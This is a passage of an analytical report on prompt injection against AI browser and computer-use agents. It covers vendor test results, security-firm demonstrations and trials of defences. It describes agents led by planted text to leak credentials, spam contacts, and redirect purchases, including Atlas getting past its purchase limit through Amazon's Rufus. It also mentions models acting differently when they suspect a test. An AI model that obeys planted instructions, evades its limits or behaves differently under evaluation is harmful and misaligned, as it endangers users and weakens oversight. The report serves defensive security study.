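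The 90.93% is the best evidence of how much an adaptive score depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it broke all 40 of the coding scenarios used before. With probes on, the rate per attempt fell to 18.21%, but every scenario still broke at least once. Anthropic considers this a stress test well beyond what real attackers could do, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios. But the weaker Shade had also trained on them, and its low rates had looked reassuring. Anthropic reports the stronger attacker only for coding, so the 0.07% for Fable 5.1 in computer use may also be due more to a weak attacker than to a robust model.

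Models differ in where they are most vulnerable. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack but often failed on a graphical interface, and Fable 5.1's failures on the Gray Swan benchmark were also concentrated in graphical interfaces. Opus 5's worst result by far, however, is in coding.

The tests on a graphical interface come closest to visual prompt injection. In the browser tests, the model may see the planted text in a screenshot or receive it as text read from the page, and Anthropic gives one combined rate for both. That rate is reasonable for judging a product, but readers can't tell from it how well an agent that works only from screenshots would resist the attacks.

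Anthropic says its current browser environments never appeared in training. It doesn't say this about the 14 computer-use scenarios, which it has apparently reused across system cards. A developer can improve its results on a reused test without training on it, for example by picking whichever version of a model scores best.

Later releases continue the trend, with less public detail. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. According to the same summary, however, the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

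A newer difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that suspects a shop page is staged might be warier of a box on it than of the same box on a real page, and the test would then understate the attack success rate. The tendency doesn't rise with every release, since Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than the models before it.

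## Findings from products in use

The product a customer installs differs from a model in a staged scenario because it comes with its own permissions, filters and logged-in accounts. Most public evidence about attacks on such products comes from security companies. Some of their researchers hijack a product themselves, usually with test accounts, to show that it can be done, and they succeeded in the demonstrations below. Others search the web for pages where real attackers have planted instructions. Neither of the two companies that describe such pages documents an agent obeying the instructions outside a test.

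### Faint text in Comet's screenshots

Comet is a browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the search company Perplexity. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, showed in October 2025 how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in an image on a web page, in pale blue letters on yellow that people can hardly see.
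2. The user takes a screenshot of the page and asks a question about it.
3. Comet extracts the faint text from the picture and gives it to the model along with the question.
4. The model treats the text as a command and uses the browser's tools to carry it out.

Comet received the instruction as pixels in a screenshot, so this is the clearest case of visual prompt injection in a shipped product. Comet's code isn't public, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a separate text-recognition program read the screenshot first. The attack needed the user to take the screenshot, whereas an agent that works from screenshots takes one itself at every step.

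Brave told Perplexity about the problem on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply and no fix.

The same post describes an attack on Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou resisted some hidden instructions but followed visible ones on the attacker's page, and the user only had to ask it to visit that page. Brave does not say whether Fellou's model received the page as text or as an image. Brave had reported the flaw in August, and again lists no reply or fix.

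### A game that six tools lost

LayerX, a browser security company, built a web page with a puzzle in which wrong answers win, and asked six AI browser tools to play it. The last step sent the agent to a page that redirected to a code repository where the user was logged in, with instructions to bring back what it found. All six agents copied login credentials from the repository and gave them to the game. LayerX had put the credentials there in a plain file for the test.

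The puzzle was visible on the page, but LayerX doesn't report whether the agents read it from a screenshot or from the page's code, so the test isn't clear evidence about visual prompt injection. The user had also asked the agents to follow the page's rules. As in *RedTeamCUA*, where the user sent the agent to a page for instructions, the agents had to notice that one step differed from the others.

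LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and lists these outcomes:

| Product | Vendor | Outcome according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | Fixed |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Anthropic | Patch failed |
| Comet | Perplexity | Report closed or ignored |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | Three smaller companies | No response |

Most of the vendors still hadn't fixed the problem when Android Authority covered the test on 30 June in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026).

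### One comment, a contact list and a shopping cart

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Its researchers considered ChatGPT Atlas the best protected of the five, and Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on it.

Both attacks began with a comment planted under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to do something ordinary, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment led Atlas to a site the researchers had built. In the first attack, that site got Atlas to open WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and send a phishing message to every contact. In the second, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A limit in its code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers spent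 a couple of days trying to get past that limit and failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

The text probably reached Atlas from the screen. The researchers noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue on a laptop than on a larger monitor. They tested this with a long page and concluded that Atlas takes a snapshot of what is in view, checks it, and then scrolls. What fits on the screen would hardly matter to an agent that reads the whole page's code at once. However, a snapshot could also be a text description of the visible part, and Zenity doesn't specify which it was. (Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* calls the instructions hidden, but Zenity describes a polished site that presented them as steps in the sign-up.)

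Zenity reported the attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February. The companies disagree about whether OpenAI then fixed the problem. Zenity wrote that there was no patch and could hardly be one, since an agentic browser is meant to read content and act on it. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, said the company had "deployed an update to address the issue" earlier in the year. Both could be partly right, because an update can block these particular attacks while leaving the agent open to others. An independent retest would help settle the question, but OpenAI planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August, four days after the talk. OpenAI said the new protections also covered browsing in the ChatGPT app.

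For the other four products, the planted text seems to have arrived mostly by routes other than the screen. The table draws on Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* and, for Claude, also SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

| Product | How the text reached the agent | What the agent did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Invisible text in an email, so not as pixels | Sent out the user's email, shared their Google Drive, and helped take over Slack and X accounts | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative"; unpatched in August |
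| Comet | Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation, then a web page; probably as text | Read local files and sent them out; took over a password manager | Perplexity blocked access to local files; Zenity got around the block twice |
| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browser's history, probably as text | Deleted servers in the user's cloud account | Zenity lists no fix |
| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browser's history, probably as text | Leaked the user's browsing history | Zenity lists no fix |

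The attack on Claude worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Because the email text was invisible, the attack is good evidence about prompt injection in a browser agent, but not about injection through text the agent reads on the screen.

### What vendors count as a fix

Perplexity stopped Comet's agent from opening local files by the route Zenity had reported, and Zenity then found a second route and a third. Such a fix blocks the demonstrated attack, but the model may still follow the next planted instruction it reads.

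Vendors also disagree with researchers about whether these findings are flaws that need fixing, as with Anthropic's "informative" label. Researchers at the University of Washington found that some agentic browsers mixed up information from different sites, probably because the agents were compressing their memory. An instruction that fails when the agent first reads it might therefore work later, after the agent has lost track of where it came from. Perplexity and OpenAI declined the researchers' report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser they tested, but it was also the least capable.

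### Pages that attackers have planted

By early July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found two campaigns on the open web, which it describes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

The first used a fake documentation site for a Python library, where an agent searching for help with that library might land. Instructions in the page's code presented buying a $3 licence, by card or cryptocurrency, as a routine step in solving the user's problem. The attacker had put them in metadata meant for search engines and in text positioned far outside the visible page, so an agent could find them only by reading the page's source. A screenshot agent would have missed the instructions but seen the page's visible payment options, which were also there to fool human developers.

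Zscaler found that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. SC Media also reported no payments of the requested sum. These payments are therefore not evidence that any agent paid. Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, suspected that the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

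To test the page, Zscaler built its own agent with browsing and payment tools, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of the models (15%) made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the share of attempts that ended in payment is unknown. It also doesn't report testing the page without the hidden instructions. The visible page asked for money too, so some of the four might have paid anyway.

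In the second campaign, the attacker imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Text hidden near the bottom of the page told AI models that the fake site was the official one. Again, the text was in the page's source and not on the screen. Zscaler gave the 26 models scraped page text and asked them which sites to trust:

- With the real DeBank site among the pages, no model trusted the fake.
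- With other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 trusted it.
- With the fake page alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it.

Zscaler combines the two mistakes into a total of 2 models out of 26, although they came from different tests. It describes the results for both campaigns as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates results from a sandbox.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected a wider range of planted text in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. Its twelve example cases include demands for donations, a $5,000 transfer and the deletion of a database. But the most common aim in its data was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Not every planted instruction is an attempted crime; one page asked for the word "cabbage" five million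 times. Unit 42 rates severity by the intent of whoever planted the text, because it has little information about which attempts succeed, so a request to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent ever obeyed it.

Both companies also describe the same fake running blog, which tries to make agents buy shoes, so their reports are not fully independent evidence of how widespread such attacks are.

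### Rendered text in criminal attacks

Nobody appears to have documented a criminal attack that depended on an agent reading rendered text. Two of Unit 42's findings come close.

Unit 42 found that visible plain text was the most common way of placing an instruction, at 37.8%. In one example, the footer of a site posing as a betting company recommended the site as the only trusted source. A screenshot agent that scrolled down could read such a footer, but so could any program that reads the page's text. Unit 42 doesn't show that an agent read it from the screen.

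The second is a scam page selling "military glasses". Its author wanted an automated advertisement checker to approve it, and planted the same message 24 times using different methods. One method drew the words on a canvas, which puts them in a picture instead of in the page's ordinary text. Unit 42 notes that some systems could read them with text recognition, but the attack didn't depend on this because the page's code carried the message in many other forms. The attack also targeted a checker rather than an agent operating a computer, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a checker in use.

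The absence of a documented case is only weak evidence that criminals haven't tried. A scanner that searches the code of web pages would easily find an off-screen paragraph but could miss words inside a photograph. Criminals may also have little reason to put instructions in images while many agents read page text, because hidden text is easy to add and human visitors don't notice it.

### What a case report can show

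Zenity's result shows that Atlas's model, classifiers and confirmation rules, as they stood in January 2026, did not together stop every planted comment. A sandbox study of the model alone could not establish this.

It can't show how often the attack works, because readers see the success and rarely learn how many attempts came before it. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries. A team that makes 200 independent attempts still has a good chance of getting a success to film:

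1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The video doesn't show how often the attack works. Zenity is more open than most about its failures. Its researchers report that Atlas immediately rejected their first, simple page and that they then worked through several safeguards one at a time, but they don't say how many attempts they made. LayerX's attack worked on all six tools it tested, but LayerX doesn't say how many puzzles it tried or how reliably the final one worked. The developers' repeated-attempt tests are better evidence of success rates, although their scenarios are artificial.

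The companies that publish these reports gain from them. LayerX sells protection for AI browsers and against prompt injection. Zenity announced a $125 million funding round alongside its Black Hat findings. Zscaler and Unit 42 name their own products as protection against the attacks they describe. Brave competes with Comet and plans to offer agentic browsing. It published its post on the day OpenAI launched Atlas, a date given in Nolan's *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (2025). These interests don't make the demonstrations false, and OpenAI's responses to Zenity support the basic finding. But a security company has little reason to report on products it failed to break, or to choose the milder of two descriptions of an attack.

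Claims can also become exaggerated as others repeat them. The OECD's AI incident monitor publishes AI-generated summaries, which the OECD says do not represent its official views. Its entry on the Zscaler campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), reports financial losses that Zscaler never documented. Another entry, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), treats Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration as actual harm to users. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would record a sandbox test and a conference demonstration as two real attacks.

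## Trials of defences

Researchers have tried to stop injected text at every stage of the agent's cycle, from the initial prompt to the final click.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to ignore the attack. In the pop-up experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried a general warning to ignore pop-ups, a specific one that also covered instructions to click, and a warning repeated at every step. Each cell gives the share of attacked steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up, followed in brackets by the share of the user's tasks it completed.

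| Warning | Screenshot agent, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark agent, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark agent, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (2%) | 91.8% (8%) | 62.1% (45.8%) |
| General | 95.9% (6%) | 93.4% (14%) | 60.3% (47.2%) |
| Specific | 52.0% (6%) | 72.3% (24%) | 60.2% (45.8%) |
| Repeated at every step | 5.9% (8%) | – | – |

The general warning did almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the agents couldn't tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen. The specific warning helped on OSWorld but hardly at all on VisualWebArena. It could also make an agent ignore instructions it needs, such as a note on a form about which button to press.

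Repeating the warning at every step seems to work much better, but the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. It also completed only 4 of its 50 tasks, compared with 9 without pop-ups or the warning. Zhang and colleagues think the emphasis on safety may have disrupted the agent's planning and aim. They don't report testing the warning on clean screens, so its effect on ordinary use is unknown. As described earlier, the researchers made this warning less effective by cutting just two words from the pop-up.

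*VPI-Bench* added a warning to four combinations of model and framework and tested each on five sites. The attack success rate fell in some of the twenty cases and rose in others. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tried warnings, blurred images and text extraction on three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and no single defence brought the attack success rate near zero on all three.

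### Training the model to rank instructions

A warning is one more piece of text for the model to weigh, whereas training can change how the model weighs text. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by role. The system message comes first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and last anything that a tool returns, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

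Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. If the user asks the agent to buy a kettle and a box on the page tells it to abandon the purchase, the two instructions conflict, and the agent ignores the box. But a box asking it to buy the kettle *and* send the user's address to a stranger is compatible with the user's request. Taken literally, the rule allows that instruction unless a higher-ranked message forbids it.

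Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on small text tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. For each task, a second model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, checked whether it worked, and revised it. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for following the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked like forbidden ones, so GPT-5-Mini could not do well by refusing everything.

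The average score for respecting the hierarchy across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about one time in eight. The model did as well as before on science and maths questions, but its win rate in ordinary chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. The training tasks were text, so these results don't show how well the hierarchy holds for words in a screenshot. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that claims of expertise can override the hierarchy in deployed models.

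Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, use a stricter rule, under which the model follows no instruction in material that the framework has labelled untrusted. Each training example has a clean version and a version with an attack inserted. An ideal model would respond to the attacked version exactly as the original model responds to the clean one:

π_ideal(reply | attacked input) = π_original(reply | clean input)

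Nobody has an ideal model to copy, so Chen and colleagues train the new model to stay close to the original model's behaviour on the clean input. They can calculate that behaviour because they made the attacked input from the clean one. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, used the original model's behaviour on the *attacked* input, which limited its security because the original model often obeys the attacker. Chen and colleagues also train on much stronger attacks, picking the best of 240 candidates.

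The researchers tested the trained model on AgentDojo, where agents work through software tools, and gave the attacker 800 attempts per task. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases against this model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The trained model showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability. The researchers also report that it resisted adaptive visual injections, although they hadn't trained it for that.

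The strict rule is harder to apply to an agent that operates a screen. Chen and colleagues exclude cases where the model should follow an instruction in the data because it fits the user's request. A computer-use agent meets such cases constantly, for example when a shop asks for a postcode. Anthropic trains Claude in conditions closer to the real setting, planting injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them.

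### Detectors that inspect the screenshot

A detector examines the screenshot before the agent does and blocks it if it appears to contain an attack. Du and colleagues designed SnapGuard to do this quickly, without a large second model:

1. SnapGuard turns the screenshot grey and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. If g is the size of that change, the visual score is its variance, φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))². A busy page scores high and a plain one low. A score below 4,450 is suspicious.
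2. It makes a copy of the screenshot in which every nearly white pixel (above 240 on a scale of 0 to 255) is inverted, to bring out pale text.
3. Text-recognition software reads both versions.
4. Simple rules search the text for invitations to click, requests for login details, links to follow and attempts to override the agent's instructions.
5. SnapGuard combines the visual and textual evidence and blocks the screen if the risk looks too high.

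The second step works best for text slightly darker than the cut-off. Grey letters at level 230 differ from a white background by 25 levels before this step and by 230 after it, because only the background flips. The black letters at 2% opacity in the earlier example flip along with the background, so they stay just as faint.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 images containing attacks and 948 harmless ones. They mainly compared it with GPT-4o prompted to detect attacks.

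| Test images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| *WASP* posts | 71% | 92% |
| *VPI-Bench*, browser cases | 82% | 89% |
| *VPI-Bench*, computer cases | 81% | 93% |
| Hidden page elements | 80% | 80% |
| Altered pixels across a page | 53% | 0% |
| Altered pictures, shown alone | 75% | 4% |
| Altered pictures, in screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Average of the eight | 66% | 55% |
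| **False alarms** | | |
| Harmless single images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |
| **Time per image** | 1.81 s | 14.50 s |

In the paper's main comparison, SnapGuard had an F1 score of 0.75 and GPT-4o had 0.71. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. SnapGuard's lead comes entirely from the attacks that alter pixels. On pop-ups, posts and the *VPI-Bench* cases, where the attacker writes readable instructions, GPT-4o caught more attacks and raised no false alarms, though SnapGuard was faster.

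The 14% false-alarm rate would be a serious nuisance. If alarms were independent, a harmless ten-step task would trigger at least one with probability 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Similar screens would tend to set off alarms together, so the real figure is probably lower. The F1 score also understates this problem, because 70% of the test images contained attacks, while hardly any screens do in ordinary use.

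Du and colleagues don't report a separate test on attacks kept out of the design process, or on attackers who revise their text after a failure. The spread from 13% to 82% suggests that performance on a new attack would depend heavily on its type. An attacker could also avoid the phrases that trigger the rules. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, WAInjectBench, detectors largely failed when an attack contained no explicit instruction. After the visual-quality filter described earlier failed, *MIRAGE* recommends looking instead at what the text means, where the action would land, or which parts of the screen users can write in.

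### Checking the action

A planted instruction usually does harm only when the framework carries out an action, so a defence can inspect the action before it runs. Unlike SnapGuard, a guard called DeAction checks the action against the user's task. It gives a second model the task, the screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action. If the action doesn't fit the task, DeAction blocks it and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

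The guard still relies on the same screen as the agent. Suppose a box displays a notice that the user's session has expired, with a button to sign in again. Signing in is a reasonable step on a shopping site, and the guard can't tell from the screenshot where the button leads. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built their attacks around this gap.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each click from outside the agent. It is mainly meant for cases where the agent misidentifies what it is clicking, either through its own error or because someone has tampered with the screenshot. Whoever deploys the guard supplies images of permitted and forbidden buttons, and texts describing permitted and forbidden intentions. One channel compares the area around the click with the images, and another compares the agent's written reasoning with the texts. If either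 channel finds a closer match to a forbidden example than to a permitted one, the guard blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

The researchers tested the defence on 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct and three wrong clicks for each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. If errors were independent, an agent that made ten correct clicks would get through all ten uninterrupted about 30% of the time. The tests covered single clicks and instructions, so they don't show how many whole tasks the agent would still complete.

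The two channels partly make up for each other's misses. In 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send", the image channel caught none of the dangerous clicks and the text channel caught all of them. But the text channel works only if the agent's reasoning reveals what it is about to do, which it didn't in the flight-booking example from the pop-up study.

The guard offers no firm guarantee. Liu and colleagues say it can't detect harm in typed text or in a series of individually harmless clicks. It may also miss anything unlike the prepared examples, and the researchers did not model an attacker who deliberately tries to fool it.

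A confirmation request leaves the decision to the user, who knows what they asked for, but it works only if it contains the relevant facts. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of an agent filling in a contact form that has a hidden field with an attacker's email address. If the request shows only the word "Submit", the user approves it. The proposed card reads the form's fields, shows the outside recipient, flags that the user never mentioned that address, and makes refusal the default. This worked example assumes a diligent user, so it doesn't show how often busy people would notice. The lower of the two success rates given earlier for Operator also assumes a diligent user.

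Permissions and sandboxing limit what a hijacked agent can reach, and they work even when nobody recognises the attack. *VPI-Bench* recommends restricting access to files, the terminal and the network. It also suggests that operating systems distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and require extra verification before an agent deletes anything. The study didn't test these proposals.

The known weaknesses of such limits come from their breadth. Permission to use a shop's site also covers the comments posted there, and a sandbox protects the user's files but not an account the agent has logged into from inside it. Narrower rules can interrupt legitimate work, as in the *SPIDES* test, and an agent may still get around them, as Atlas did with its purchase limit.

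### Fixing the plan before reading the screen

A stronger guarantee is possible if the agent decides what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, split the agent into two models that an ordinary program connects. For the kettle, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a complete plan with branches, for example to open the shop's site, close a cookie notice if there is one, find the kettle, read the price, and click the purchase button if the price is under £40.
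2. The program runs the plan line by line.
3. When the plan needs information, the program asks a perception model, which sees the screenshot and returns a value such as a price or a button's position.
4. The program uses that value to choose between branches that the planner has already written.

If a box on the page contains a request for the user's address, the perception model may read it, but the planner never does, and the program can't take an action that isn't in the plan. This property, called control flow integrity, means that the plan fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. It holds however persuasive the text is, including for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

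An attacker can still cause the perception model to misread the screen, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, the perception model returns the position of the fake one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site.

The researchers tried two extra checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack in static Google ads, which the code labels as advertisements, but not in ads that used the more flexible HTML5 format. A second model used as a checker couldn't separate fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. Conventional security rules would also be hard to write. A rule such as "email only known contacts" can be applied to a function that sends email, but the effect of a click at a pair of coordinates can't be determined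 without the screenshot.

Agents complete far fewer tasks with the design in place. The researchers measured this by retesting each agent on the OSWorld tasks it had completed without the design.

| Agent | Tasks | One attempt | Any of three | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |

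According to the paper's abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure is for Claude with five attempts, and it assumes that someone can pick out the attempt that worked. With one attempt, Claude retained 28%. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also have had lasting effects, such as buying the wrong item. The comparison also favoured the design, because the researchers limited the undefended Claude to 15 steps, and it scored 37.7% instead of the published 58.1%.

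The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. On the full benchmark, UI-TARS scored 24.4% alone. With the design, it scored 29.0% when allowed three attempts, but 22.0% on the same tasks with one attempt.

The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many with the second opinion. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, because the planner had to account for screens it had no access to. The design also works poorly when the steps to follow are on the page, as in *RedTeamCUA*, because the planner never receives them.

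### Why a fixed set of attacks proves little

Most of these trials used attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In such a test, a bad result is much more informative than a good one. A warning that fails against an old pop-up is unlikely to do better against a new one. But the developers of a successful defence may have tuned it to the attacks in the test, and a real attacker can keep changing the text until an attack works.

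SnapGuard, for example, missed 34% of the attacks in its test. If each new version of an attack had an independent 34% chance of getting past it, an attacker with ten versions would get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98%

Versions of the same attack resemble one another, which lowers the odds that one will get through, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than chance. The agent must also obey the text that gets through. Meta-SecAlign's own paper reported that fixed attacks on the defence succeeded less than 10% of the time, but according to Chen and colleagues, later adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

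Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran the same kind of test on defences for agents that see the screen, with 10 defence set-ups for screenshot agents and 11 for agents that also receive a list of page elements. The defences included warnings, SnapGuard and DeAction. A language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's explanations or the agent's responses as feedback. The attacker knew the user's task and how the defence worked, but couldn't see inside its model. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed into a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file before the defence raised an alarm.

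The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups. Many real attackers would have less information and would be unable to query the defended agent. However, successful pages also worked on other agents without changes, so an attacker could prepare them on one agent and use them against another.

### Can developers solve the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Attack success rates have since fallen substantially in some tests, and reached zero in Anthropic's July 2026 browser test with auto mode.

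The two companies disagree less than this contrast suggests. When Anthropic announced that 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser succeeded, it also called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Its stated aim is for agents to do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk", which leaves room for some attacks to succeed.

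The argument for OpenAI's view is that an agent must act on some of what it reads, so an attacker can always try new wording that makes a harmful step look like part of the task. Better training and detectors make such attacks harder but don't rule them out. The plan-first design rules out one kind of attack because the planner never reads the text on the screen. But it still allows branch steering, and on the first attempt Claude completed fewer than a third of the tasks it usually completes without this design.

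An imperfect defence can still be useful. If an attack rarely works and a hijacked agent can't reach much, many attackers may find it unprofitable. This depends on success rates staying low against attackers who practise on the defence, and the evidence for that is mixed so far. *SecPO* held up well over 800 attempts per task, but Opus 5's low rate in coding didn't stay low against Gray Swan's stronger attacker, and the zero rate in the browser test was measured with attacks developed on an older model.
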